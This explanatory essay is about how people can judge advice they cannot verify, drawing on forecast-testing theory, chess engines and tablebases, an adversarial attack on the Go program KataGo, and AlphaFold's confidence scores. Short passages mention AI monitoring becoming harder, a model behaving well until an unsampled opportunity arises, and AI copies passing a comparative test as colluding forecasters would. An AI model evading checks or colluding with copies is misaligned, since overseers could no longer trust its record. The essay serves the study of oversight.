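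An alternative is to watch models while they work, typically by having one AI model review another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models to warn that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

For some kinds of work, an overseer can avoid the problem by letting the model answer real requests, then picking some of the answers at random and examining them closely. Since the model could not have known which answers the overseer would pick, the checked answers are a fair sample of the rest, and the 3/*n* rule applies to them. This doesn't help if the first serious error does irreversible damage, or if a model behaves well until a rare opportunity that the sample does not include.

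### How to pass a test without knowing anything

An adviser who gives probabilities instead of definite answers can also build a good record by choosing forecasts that offset earlier errors. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability of rain each evening for the next day, and a tester requires the average forecast to match the share of rainy days. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a recipe for passing this test while knowing nothing about the weather. The forecaster starts with 50%, then forecasts 100% whenever the average forecast so far is below the share of rainy days and 0% whenever it is above. After 100 days, the two differ by only half a percentage point. After the first day, the recipe amounts to predicting that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's.

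A tester who requires proper calibration, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, will catch this forecaster, because some of the "100%" days will be dry. But Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that an ignorant forecaster can pass this test too, by choosing forecasts partly at random. A fixed rule would not be enough, because for any such rule there is a possible sequence of weather in which it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. If the forecaster draws each forecast at random, no sequence of weather can reliably contradict the forecasts in this way.

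Sandroni generalized the result in 2003. As Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, summarize it, any test of a finite series of forecasts that passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can also be passed, with high probability, by one who knows nothing. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that collecting data indefinitely does not help the tester, as long as the verdict at any time depends only on the forecasts made and the weather observed up to then. Their proof treats the test as a game:

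1. The forecaster plays against an imaginary opponent, called Nature, who chooses the weather. The forecaster wins by passing the test. Both may choose at random.
2. Suppose the forecaster knew the probabilities that Nature was using. They could simply announce them. A fair test seldom fails someone who states the true probabilities, say at most 5% of the time, so the forecaster would win at least 95% of the time.
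3. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every random strategy that Nature might use. By a minimax theorem, a standard result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the forecaster then also has a single random strategy that wins almost 95% of the time against all of them.
4. That strategy depends on the test but not on the weather. A forecaster who knows the test can adopt it before the first day and will pass almost as often as an informed one.

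The theorem in the third step holds only under technical conditions, and much of the proof shows that the game can meet them. The main idea is in the second step: a tester who promises not to fail informed forecasters must give ignorant ones the same protection. On a single day, for example, a forecaster who says "50%" must pass whether or not it rains. If the tester failed that forecast after rain, someone who knew that the chance really was 50% would fail half the time.

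The 3/*n* rule still holds. A person who guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions will practically never get 300 right in a row. The theorem covers testers who will accept any probabilities as long as they are true. It does not cover a tester who requires 300 right answers, because that tester would fail even the best expert if the questions were about coin tosses.

When a well-calibrated language model says it is 90% confident, it is right about 90% of the time. This does not show that the model knows much about the subject, since an adviser who always states the same probability can also be perfectly calibrated. That limit weakens the case for numerical confidence in language models. To judge how much a model knows, a tester also has to look at how often it gives high or low probabilities and turns out to be right.

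The theorem's assumptions suggest further ways of catching an ignorant forecaster. It assumes that the forecaster knows the test, or at least the odds that the tester will choose each of several tests. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy reliably passes every test of this kind. The theorem also assumes that the forecaster can forecast one day at a time. Ignorant forecasters cannot reliably pass some tests that require a complete theory at the start, including what they would predict after weather that never occurs. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) describes a test that requires less. The expert has to name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction, and the tester considers only theories that someone could learn from data.

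A tester can also give up the promise to pass every informed forecaster. The economist Colin Stewart shows that testing is generally possible if the tester starts with some beliefs about how the process works and accepts what those beliefs imply is a small risk of failing a real expert. Fortnow and Vohra instead limit the forecaster's computing power. They construct a test that an ignorant forecaster can be sure of fooling only by solving computationally difficult problems. This offers some reassurance, but less when the forecaster is an AI, which has far more computing power than a person working by hand.

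### Setting one forecaster against another

It is easier to test which of two forecasters knows more than to test whether a single forecaster knows anything. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proposes a test that multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to what actually happened, and favours the forecaster with the larger product. Suppose an informed forecaster gives one of two outcomes a 90% chance each day for ten days, and is right on nine of them. Their product is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. A rival who says "50%" every day gets 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. A tester who initially thought the two were equally likely to be the informed one should now favour the first by about 40 to 1.

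The second step of the earlier proof fails when the ignorant forecaster faces a rival who knows the truth. Suppose Nature picks one of several climates at random and then produces weather from it. An ignorant forecaster who is alone can announce the average of the climates, which is a true description of the whole procedure. But an informed rival knows which climate Nature picked and gives sharper forecasts, so the average loses. According to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, a tester can reach any desired precision within a fixed time without knowing anything about the process beforehand.

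*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) extends the calibration test to compare forecasters. The test groups days by the pair of forecasts given. If one forecaster said "40%" and the other "30%" on many of the same days, the share of those days with rain cannot match both forecasts, so at least one forecaster fails. An informed forecaster passes with certainty in the long run, whatever the others do. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside an informed one fails under all but a small set (in a technical sense) of possible weather processes. Unlike Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, this one has no fixed length that works against every strategy an ignorant forecaster might use.

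Both tests require forecasts that the tester can compare with events, and their results depend on who takes part. In Feinberg and Stewart's version, the forecasters announce their probabilities at the same time so that an ignorant one can't copy the other. If neither forecaster is informed, the product test still produces a winner. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version for that case. It almost never passes two ignorant forecasters together, but it also fails some informed ones.

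The stricter version also assumes that the forecasters do not coordinate their random choices, because two ignorant forecasters who did could act as a single forecaster and pass. AI systems could come close to this without planning to collude, since two copies of a model given the same information will tend to produce similar probabilities. Where the copies never disagree, the tester learns no more from comparing them than from testing one. Unlike a judge in a debate, the tester doesn't have to follow either side's reasoning, but does need a rival whose forecasts differ and, for the firmest results, one who knows the answer.

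## Chess moves that players cannot explain

For decades, chess players have copied moves they cannot explain. Their experience is useful for studying how people judge such answers because games have winners and, once only a few pieces are left, anyone can look up the right move. The moves come from two kinds of program. An endgame tablebase stores a complete calculation for a limited set of positions. A chess engine can play any position, but it chooses moves using search and learned estimates, and players trust it because of its history of winning.

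### Working backwards from checkmate

An *endgame tablebase* lists every possible position with a given set of pieces, together with the result if both sides play perfectly. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, recounts how Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained the program he had written for king and queen against king and rook. If White has the queen, the program goes through these steps:

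1. It lists every legal position with these four pieces, about 1.9 million in all.
2. It finds the positions in which Black is in checkmate and marks them 0.
3. It takes back one White move from each of them. From the positions this produces, White can give mate in one, so the program marks them 1.
4. It looks for positions in which every legal move by Black leads to a position it has already marked. Black cannot escape from these, so the program marks them 2.
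5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with higher numbers until it finds nothing more to mark.

White cannot force a win from any position that remains unmarked. If *d*(*p*) is the number for position *p*, the rule is

*d*(*p*) = 1 + the lowest *d* that White can move to, when it is White's turn;

If it is Black's turn and all of Black's moves lead to marked positions, then *d*(*p*) = 1 + the highest *d* among the positions Black can move to.

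White plays perfectly by always moving to the lowest number, and Black resists longest by moving to the highest. Thompson's program took half a day on a mainframe and marked more than 1.7 million positions. Programmers have since completed tablebases for all of the about 424 trillion positions with up to seven pieces.

A tablebase contains positions and numbers, but no reasons such as "drive the king to the edge of the board". Yet a player has better grounds for trusting its moves than for trusting almost any other advice, because each number is worked out from earlier ones, starting from checkmate. To check for bugs, programmers run a second program that confirms every number agrees with the numbers one move later. Neither the calculation nor the check requires anyone to understand why a particular move wins.

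A tablebase's result is certain only under the rules that the program used. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Some tablebases ignore this rule, so a position they list as won may be a draw in a tournament. Tablebases also leave out castling. The composer Erik Pogosyants published a puzzle whose solution ended with mate by castling. The tablebase did not include his solution, although it did find another way to win.

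Perfect play is also not always the best way to beat a person. Friedel reports that Thompson's computer would sometimes give up its queen for the rook in drawn positions, since the result was a draw either way. A human player would have kept the queen and hoped for a mistake.

### Grandmasters against perfect defence

Strong players told Thompson and Friedel that winning with the queen was easy, then failed against the computer's defence. The best-known of them was Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, who played the computer in 1977. Perfect play from his starting position would have forced mate or won the rook within 31 moves, but he could not do it in 50. Browne then studied the ending, tried again from another position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move, the last one allowed.

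Friedel also tells of a 14-year-old guest, the future grandmaster Peter Leko, who said he could win the ending and then failed. Leko worked out the method in his head that night, lying in bed, and the next morning he beat the computer without a mistake. The computer's moves had been just as reliable the evening before, when he could not make sense of them, so his confusion reflected only what he did not yet know.

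A night's thought may not be enough to understand longer endings. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, reported a six-piece position in which the winning side needs 243 moves to reach a decisive capture and 262 to reach checkmate. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé played through the moves and thought that a grandmaster would understand them no better than a beginner. He compared the experience to "being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian".

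Tablebases have also made it possible to check the work of earlier experts, and Stiller's history of the subject includes several wrong verdicts that were accepted for a long time. Salvio in 1634 and Lolli in 1763 both judged queen against two bishops to be generally drawn, and players accepted this until Thompson's program found wins of up to 71 moves. In 1851 Horwitz and Kling published an analysis of two bishops against a knight that was still influential more than a century later. The endgame scholar John Roycroft questioned it in 1972, and two independent computer analyses then proved it wrong.

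The expert with better credentials could also be wrong about these questions. Friedrich Amelung, who edited a newspaper chess column in Riga and had managed a mirror factory, claimed that two knights had no hope against a rook and bishop. Max Euwe, a mathematician and former world champion, rejected this claim in 1940. Tablebases show that the side with the rook and bishop wins from 95% of positions, although some wins take far more than fifty moves.

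Human analysts were sometimes right. In 1864 Alfred Crosskill claimed that rook and bishop against rook could take more than fifty moves to win, and Thompson's program confirmed it. But all the analysts had the same difficulty seeing a win that was 71 moves long, so Lolli's agreement with Salvio was weak evidence, even if he reached his verdict independently.

### What supports an engine's move

Nobody can build a tablebase for the 32 pieces at the start of a game, so engines have to estimate. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) describes the basic method, which has not changed since 1950. An engine looks through possible continuations, evaluates the positions they lead to, and assumes that each side will choose its best moves.

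Suppose a chess engine is choosing between two moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to the first move lead to positions that the engine scores at +3 and −1, measured in pawns. The replies to the second lead to +0.5 and +0.3. The opponent will pick the reply that is worse for the engine, so the first move is worth −1 and the second +0.3, and the engine plays the second. Stockfish, the strongest engine, searches many moves ahead in this way and evaluates millions of positions per second.

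The estimates at the end of each line come from a neural network, a program whose settings developers adjust through training rather than by hand. AlphaZero, an engine from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its network estimates who will win and suggests promising moves, and its search spends more time on those moves.

An engine can therefore go wrong in ways that a tablebase cannot. The network may misjudge the position at the end of a line, or the search may skip the reply that refutes a move. The main reason to trust an engine's move is that the engine wins. Chess players measure this with Elo ratings, under which a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score, on average,

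1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. This is good evidence that most of the stronger player's moves are sound. It says much less about any particular move, since a player can make an occasional mistake and still win nearly every game.

Even a correct engine move may be a bad choice for the person who copies it, because the engine's evaluation assumes that perfect moves will follow. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, models how hard those moves are to find. If the best move is better than the second best by Δ, the chance that a player picks it over the second best is

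*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)),

where Δ₀ is smaller for players who can detect smaller differences. Barthelemy sets it at 1 pawn for beginners and 0.1 for experts. Suppose that the best move is always better by half a pawn. A beginner then finds it 62% of the time, but finds eight in a row (four for each side) only about 2% of the time. An expert finds all eight 95% of the time.

Barthelemy applied the model to 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship and concluded that engine evaluations often have little practical value for non-experts. He did not test this on players, and the model probably overstates the problem. It counts the second-best move as a failure even when that move is nearly as good, which is when players are most likely to choose it. Still, a beginner who copies one brilliant sacrifice from an engine and then has to play on alone may well be worse off than with a duller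 move.

### Go programs that lost to bad play

The board game Go provides the clearest warning about relying on an engine's results. The program KataGo plays better than the best human professionals. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained another program solely to beat it. Ordinary amateurs could beat their program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

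In Go, players place stones to surround territory and to surround and capture enemy stones. The attacking program let KataGo form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. He said a human player would easily have noticed the danger.

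KataGo earned its record against opponents who were trying to play well and had little reason to build such rings. Such a record supports trust in the program's next move in an ordinary game, but gives much weaker support when an opponent can search for positions in which the program fails. No opponent could find such a position in a correct tablebase, because it holds the right result for every position in its range.

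Developers and researchers then tried to repair the weakness by training KataGo on examples of the ring positions, running repeated rounds in which attacker and defender each learned from the other, and building a program with a different kind of network. In a 2024 follow-up study, several of the same researchers found that some of these defences stopped the known attacks. But newly trained attackers still beat every defended program, mostly with new versions of the ring, so the defences had not fixed the underlying cause.

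Pelrine's wins also complicate the advice to defer to a stronger player. An amateur who disagrees with KataGo is wrong on nearly every move of a normal game, but in these positions the amateur was right and could see why. Someone who notices a specific danger that a program's move doesn't seem to address, rather than just finding the move strange, has a reason to check further.

### Learning from AlphaZero's moves

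An engine's good moves may have ideas behind them that people could learn. Some of these ideas are familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network. But the match between human concepts and a network's may be only partial. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early stages of the network's processing, but only 50–65% in the later ones.

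In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. All four held or had held world championship titles.

The search for ideas began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero chose (*z*⁺) and lines that it rejected (*z*⁻), and looked for a set of weights *v* such that

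*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step.

In other words, they looked for a quantity that was higher throughout the chosen line than in the rejected ones. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They then picked the set of weights that satisfied this condition with the smallest total size, so that most weights were zero. They called each resulting *v* a concept.

Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained the early version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

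Each grandmaster first tried to solve about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and continuations, but without a verbal explanation or names for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The four grandmasters' scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12 (0 to 42%), from 4 to 7 out of 12 (33 to 58%), from 3 to 5 out of 12 (25 to 42%) and from 6 to 7 out of 16 (38 to 44%). The published table gives the last score as 7 out of 15, but the 6% rise beside it fits 16.

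In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen several moves later. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The bishop's detour seems to waste time until a player has seen the whole line, and then it is quite easy to explain.

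The results are encouraging but weak evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who practised on the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers, or who studied its moves from unrelated positions. They made the second comparison only with the AI student. The grandmasters might have improved because they got used to the task, or because their second set of puzzles was easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may simply have prompted players to look for strange moves, though they think players this strong do so anyway.

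The sample was also tiny. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of only 0.12, which seems too small. The eight rises and two falls add up to 11 extra puzzles, so the usual calculation from the differences between concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be more than chance, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

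An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's. This is a reasonable standard, since AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, but players got no credit for a different move that was equally good, and would have scored a point for copying one of AlphaZero's mistakes. The experiment therefore measured whether people could learn to predict AlphaZero, not whether they could tell its good moves from its bad ones. The reason to believe its moves were good was still its results against other players.

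### Explanations that fit the wrong positions

Players can now ask a language model to explain a move in words. Press and Golubev tested how good such explanations are. They took 100 positions from master games and used Stockfish to generate continuations after the best move and after a weaker one. A language model then had to find a property that was present after the best move and absent after the weaker one, and write it as a short program that a computer could test on new positions.

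Some of the test positions were traps, in which the good move had been played but a later mistake had thrown away the advantage. They looked much like the successful positions, but a property that explained the advantage should have disappeared along with it. The models often named details that had nothing to do with the advantage. Claude Fable 5 proposed that White's queen was on one particular square and Black's on another. Opus 5 proposed that each side had a queen and at least one rook. Both statements were true of the examples the models had seen, but also of every trap.

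The eight models scored between 3.1% and 17.3%. Each property's score is its accuracy on whichever of three groups it did worst on (good positions, bad positions or traps), so these figures are not the share of explanations that were right. Tossing a coin for every position would score about 35% on average. The low scores therefore mean that the proposed properties usually failed completely on at least one group.

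Press and Golubev got better results by having the models propose general properties first. They kept only properties that were more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, then picked those that best fitted the move. Scores rose to between 17.4% and 29.6%. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and preferred those from the new method in 60% of cases, but the margin of error includes 50%. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time, so even experts may find it hard to say which explanation is better.

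A poor explanation does not weaken the evidence for the move, which came from Stockfish, but it does harm when a player applies it to other positions. The player can see on the board that both sides have a queen and a rook, and this may make the explanation more convincing, although this fact has no bearing on who is winning. Press and Golubev also point out that their test shows whether a property separates good positions from bad ones, not whether the engine used it.

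### Players who overrule a master

Accepting too little good advice can do as much harm as accepting bad advice. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) asked 102 players at tournaments in Lebanon to judge who was ahead in 20 positions, and by how much. Players chose from four answers, and a chess engine's evaluation determined which was right. After ten positions, players saw an adviser's answers to the same ten and could change their own. One adviser was an international master, rated above everyone in the experiment, who was right 75% of the time. The other played only for fun and was right 15% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

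The master's advice raised both halves of the players by 9.6 percentage points, the weaker half from 32.9% to 42.5% correct and the stronger half from 41.2% to 50.8%. Bouacida and colleagues calculate how well players would have done if they had followed an adviser whenever that adviser was more likely than they were to be right. With the master's advice, the weaker players still fell 30 points short of this, and the stronger players 22 points short. The weaker players therefore gained only about a quarter of what they could have from the advice.

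Half of the participants knew which adviser they were getting. When the weaker players among them disagreed with the master, they kept their own answer 47% of the time. If the player is right 33% of the time, the master is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the odds favour the master by (0.75 × 0.67)/(0.25 × 0.33), or about 6 to 1. The players knew the master's rating but not his 75% success rate, so they could not have calculated these odds exactly. Still, they should have known from his rating that he was much better than they were.

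The adviser's rating was a good cue, and both weaker and stronger players gave it some weight, but not enough. When they disagreed with the adviser, weaker players switched to the master's exact answer 39% of the time and to the casual player's 14% of the time. For stronger players, the figures were 43% and 10%.

The other participants knew only that the adviser was equally likely to be the master or the casual player. Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that these players could tell good advice from bad, even though they played tournament chess and had already thought about each position. Rejecting the advice was also more reasonable here, because such an adviser is right 45% of the time on average. By the same calculation, the odds favour this adviser over a weaker player by only 1.7 to 1, and over a stronger player by less than 1.2 to 1.

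It is unclear why players resisted the master. They may have been overconfident, or attached to answers they had spent time on. Bouacida and colleagues suspected that players wanted to stay in control, but those who expressed a stronger wish for control on a questionnaire were no more likely to keep their answers. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people accepted a language model's advice much more readily. Those people could talk with the model, and most did not regularly practise what they were asked about. The chess players might also have deferred more to an engine, which they regard as the standard of correctness.

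All of these advisers were trying to be right. Players who know that an adviser may be lying have a better reason to keep their own answers.

### Telling an engine's moves from a person's

If players could recognize good moves by their look, they should notice when an opponent is secretly using an engine. The economist and grandmaster David Smerdon tested this in an eight-player tournament. Before each round, he told some players that they would receive engine suggestions at critical moments. Players could later spend points to accuse others of having had help, and they gained or lost points depending on whether they were right. PedroPinhata reports in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* that 69% of the accusations were correct.

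Smerdon assumes that guesses would be right 50% of the time. On that assumption, an accusation raised the odds that an opponent had received help from even to about 2.2 to 1. That is some evidence, but far too little to justify punishing anyone. The players also chose whom to accuse, so the figure excludes games in which they were too unsure to make an accusation.

Players were not more suspicious when an opponent had played more engine moves or when the difference in ratings was larger. The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made. Smerdon suspects that players were looking for someone else to blame. Whatever the reason, they were relying on their own play, which is weak evidence of where the opponent's moves came from.

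Smerdon also gave an online test to more than 4,000 people. They looked at seven complete games, with an engine's evaluation after every move, and decided whether one of the players had cheated. They could analyse the games with other engines. On average they were right about 54% of the time, and people with more than ten years of chess experience were right 58% of the time. Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players, judged three of the seven games correctly.

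Seeing how good each move was barely helped the participants detect cheating. Strong players often find the engine's choice on their own, especially when it is obvious, so a good move is only weak evidence of cheating. To judge a game properly, the participants would have needed to know how often an honest player of the same strength finds equally difficult moves, and they could not learn that from seven unrelated games.

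## Protein structures accepted without a derivation

Biologists rely on AlphaFold much as chess players rely on an engine. Its record is excellent, but its answers come without reasons. However, AlphaFold also estimates the likely error in each part of a predicted structure, and biologists can often check that part afterwards by measurement. Philosophers therefore use it as a test case for whether science can depend on a tool that nobody fully understands.

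### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape affects what the protein does and where a drug could attach to it. Biologists can measure the shape, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, but this may take months for a single protein.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids and the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes too, so amino acids that have changed together during evolution are probably close to each other. AlphaFold outputs coordinates for the protein's atoms, with scores for how accurate they are likely to be. Most of the evidence so far concerns AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released in 2021. AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024 and also predicts how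 proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

A derivation from physics would start with the forces between atoms and work out which shape is stable. AlphaFold's developers instead adjusted a neural network until its outputs matched structures that people had already measured. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of these structures, held about 170,000 in 2020 (Zakharova, *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*). Biologists still know no general principle for calculating how any given protein folds, so the developers could not build one into the program, and nobody can check its outputs against one.

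The training did include some physics. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, points to penalties for shapes in which atoms overlap or bonds have implausible lengths. These penalties discourage impossible shapes, but a chain of several hundred residues can take a vast number of possible ones, and the network learns which of these to predict only from the measured examples.

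By 2022, DeepMind's public database contained 214 million predicted structures, more than a thousand for every measured one. Most will never be confirmed by measurement.

### Predicting structures before anyone publishes them

The main evidence for AlphaFold's accuracy comes from the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure. Experimenters tell the organizers about structures they have not yet made public. The organizers release the proteins' sequences, and research groups send in predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures without knowing who made each prediction.

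Before CASP, researchers usually tested their methods on published structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that even careful researchers who know the answer risk tilting their predictions towards it. A blind test removes that risk by keeping the answer from them.

CASP's best-known score is the GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as possible and calculate

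GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4,

where *P*₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström of their measured position, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. If 80% of residues are within 1 Å, 95% within 2 Å, 98% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is about 93.

A prediction that scores above 90 is nearly as good as a measurement. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review by Google DeepMind staff, reports that predictions rarely scored that high before 2020, when AlphaFold 2 did so for most of the proteins in the contest. The Decoder reports that it did so for 70 of nearly 100. One team of experimenters suspected fraud because the prediction matched their own unpublished structure so closely, until the organizers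 told them that AlphaFold had done equally well on other proteins.

*AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, a blog post by a researcher in the field, reports that the scientists whose research programmes AlphaFold had partly made obsolete were the most unanimous about its significance. These scientists had the most reason to dispute the result, so a novice who looks at experts' interests, as Goldman recommends, should give their agreement more weight than praise from DeepMind. They also had the scores, so they didn't need to trust DeepMind or each other's impressions.

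In CASP16, held in 2024, the assessment of single proteins found that the predictors as a group had missed no folds (a fold is the overall arrangement of a chain). They still had trouble with irregular stretches, shortened sequences and proteins that change shape when they meet another chain. Combinations of several chains were much harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of these to high accuracy.

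Many of the groups in that category ran AlphaFold thousands of times with different settings and then had to choose which result to submit first. The best groups' lead shrank when the assessors counted only each group's first choice, because the best groups were not much better than others at recognizing their own best predictions. Recognizing a good answer is a separate ability from producing one, and users need both.

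In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues write that the early CASP contests tested whether prediction was useful at all, while recent ones mostly test how close it is to making experiments unnecessary. The organizers nevertheless saw signs of a plateau in some areas in 2024. Groups had until the end of August 2026 to submit predictions for the next round, CASP17, and the organizers scheduled the conference for December.

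Each contest tests about a hundred proteins, so its results have the limits of any short track record. The sample also includes only proteins that someone managed to measure. A biologist who looks up one of the other 214 million needs to know how accurate that particular prediction is.

### Reading the confidence scores

AlphaFold gives each residue a score called the *pLDDT* (predicted local distance difference test). The test compares a predicted structure with a measured one. It takes the distances between a residue and its neighbours, finds the percentage that the prediction got right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four percentages. When no measured structure exists, AlphaFold estimates what the result would be. Its developers trained it to do this on proteins whose structures they knew, but AlphaFold does not check the estimate against anything when it makes a new prediction.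 Users generally treat scores above 90 as very high confidence and scores below 70 as low.

The pLDDT is local, so a high score for every residue does not mean that the whole structure is right. AlphaFold provides a separate measure for judging the whole structure, the *predicted aligned error* (PAE). The PAE for residues *i* and *j* is AlphaFold's estimate of the error in the position of residue *i*, in ångströms, when the predicted and true structures are aligned at residue *j*.

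Take an invented protein of 300 residues. Residues 1 to 140 form one compact unit, or domain, and residues 161 to 300 form another, with a loose linker between them. The pLDDT is about 93 in both domains and 45 in the linker. The average PAE values are:

| Expected error in | Structures matched at the first domain | Structures matched at the second domain |
|---|---|---|
| First domain | 2 Å | 25 Å |
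| Second domain | 25 Å | 2 Å |

A biologist can rely on the shape of each domain but not on how the two domains are arranged, which AlphaFold marked as little better than a guess. The picture on the screen will still show one definite arrangement, perhaps with a groove between the domains where a drug looks likely to bind. Someone who designed a drug to fit that groove would be relying on the least certain part of the prediction.

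A small error in the linker can cause this. If the true angle between the domains differs from the predicted angle by 30 degrees, a residue 40 Å from the hinge will be about 21 Å from its predicted position, even though every distance within its own domain is correct. The pLDDT can therefore be high in both domains when the angle between them is badly wrong. Researchers who use AlphaFold to interpret X-ray data have software that splits a prediction into domains based on the PAE, so they can place each domain separately.

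The scores are useful only if they are accurate, and protein design offers some evidence that they are. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe researchers who designed proteins to attach to a chosen target and kept only those with an average AlphaFold PAE between the two proteins below 10 Å. This raised their success rate eightfold to thirtyfold.

### Confident predictions compared with measurements

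*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with published structures of the same proteins, and compared both with 102 maps, based on X-ray data, of where the electrons were. The maps were made without the published structures but with help from AlphaFold's predictions, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

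As a baseline, the researchers used pairs of measurements of the same protein in different crystals. The two measurements in a pair differ slightly because proteins are flexible and neighbouring molecules press on them.

| Score for the residue | Median error | Share more than 2 Å out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
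| Same protein measured in two crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence scores are informative, since the error rises as the score falls. But one in ten of the residues with the highest confidence was more than 2 Å from its measured position. Some of these differences may reflect real flexibility in the protein, though they are twice as common as differences of this size between two crystals of the same protein.

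Suppose a biologist counts positions within 2 Å as right and accepts only residues that score above 90. On these figures, the biologist would accept about 89% of the right positions and 66% of the wrong ones, a discernment of roughly 23 percentage points. Most of the wrong positions pass this rule because 86% of all residues in the sample scored above 90. Among all human proteins, only 36% of residues score above 90 and 42% score below 70, so the same rule would probably exclude many more errors. Many of the low-scoring stretches have no fixed shape to predict.

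How much an error matters depends on the use. A biologist comparing the overall shapes of distantly related proteins can ignore an error of 1 Å, because such proteins often differ by 2 or 3 Å, but a chemist fitting a drug into a pocket cannot. The chemist depends especially on side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the backbone. Among side chains with scores of at least 70, 20% differed clearly from the published structure and 7% were incompatible with the X-ray data. The rate of incompatibility was also 7% among residues that the original publications had mentioned by name, so AlphaFold was no more accurate about the residues that biologists cared about most.

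An expert could not have found these errors by looking at a prediction. AlphaFold's structures did slightly better than the published ones on the usual tests of whether bonds and angles are plausible. For example, 0.2% of AlphaFold's side chains had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5% in the published structures. Yet the published structures matched the X-ray maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56. AlphaFold had learned what proteins generally look like, so an expert who judged the structures by how typical they looked would have preferred the less accurate model.

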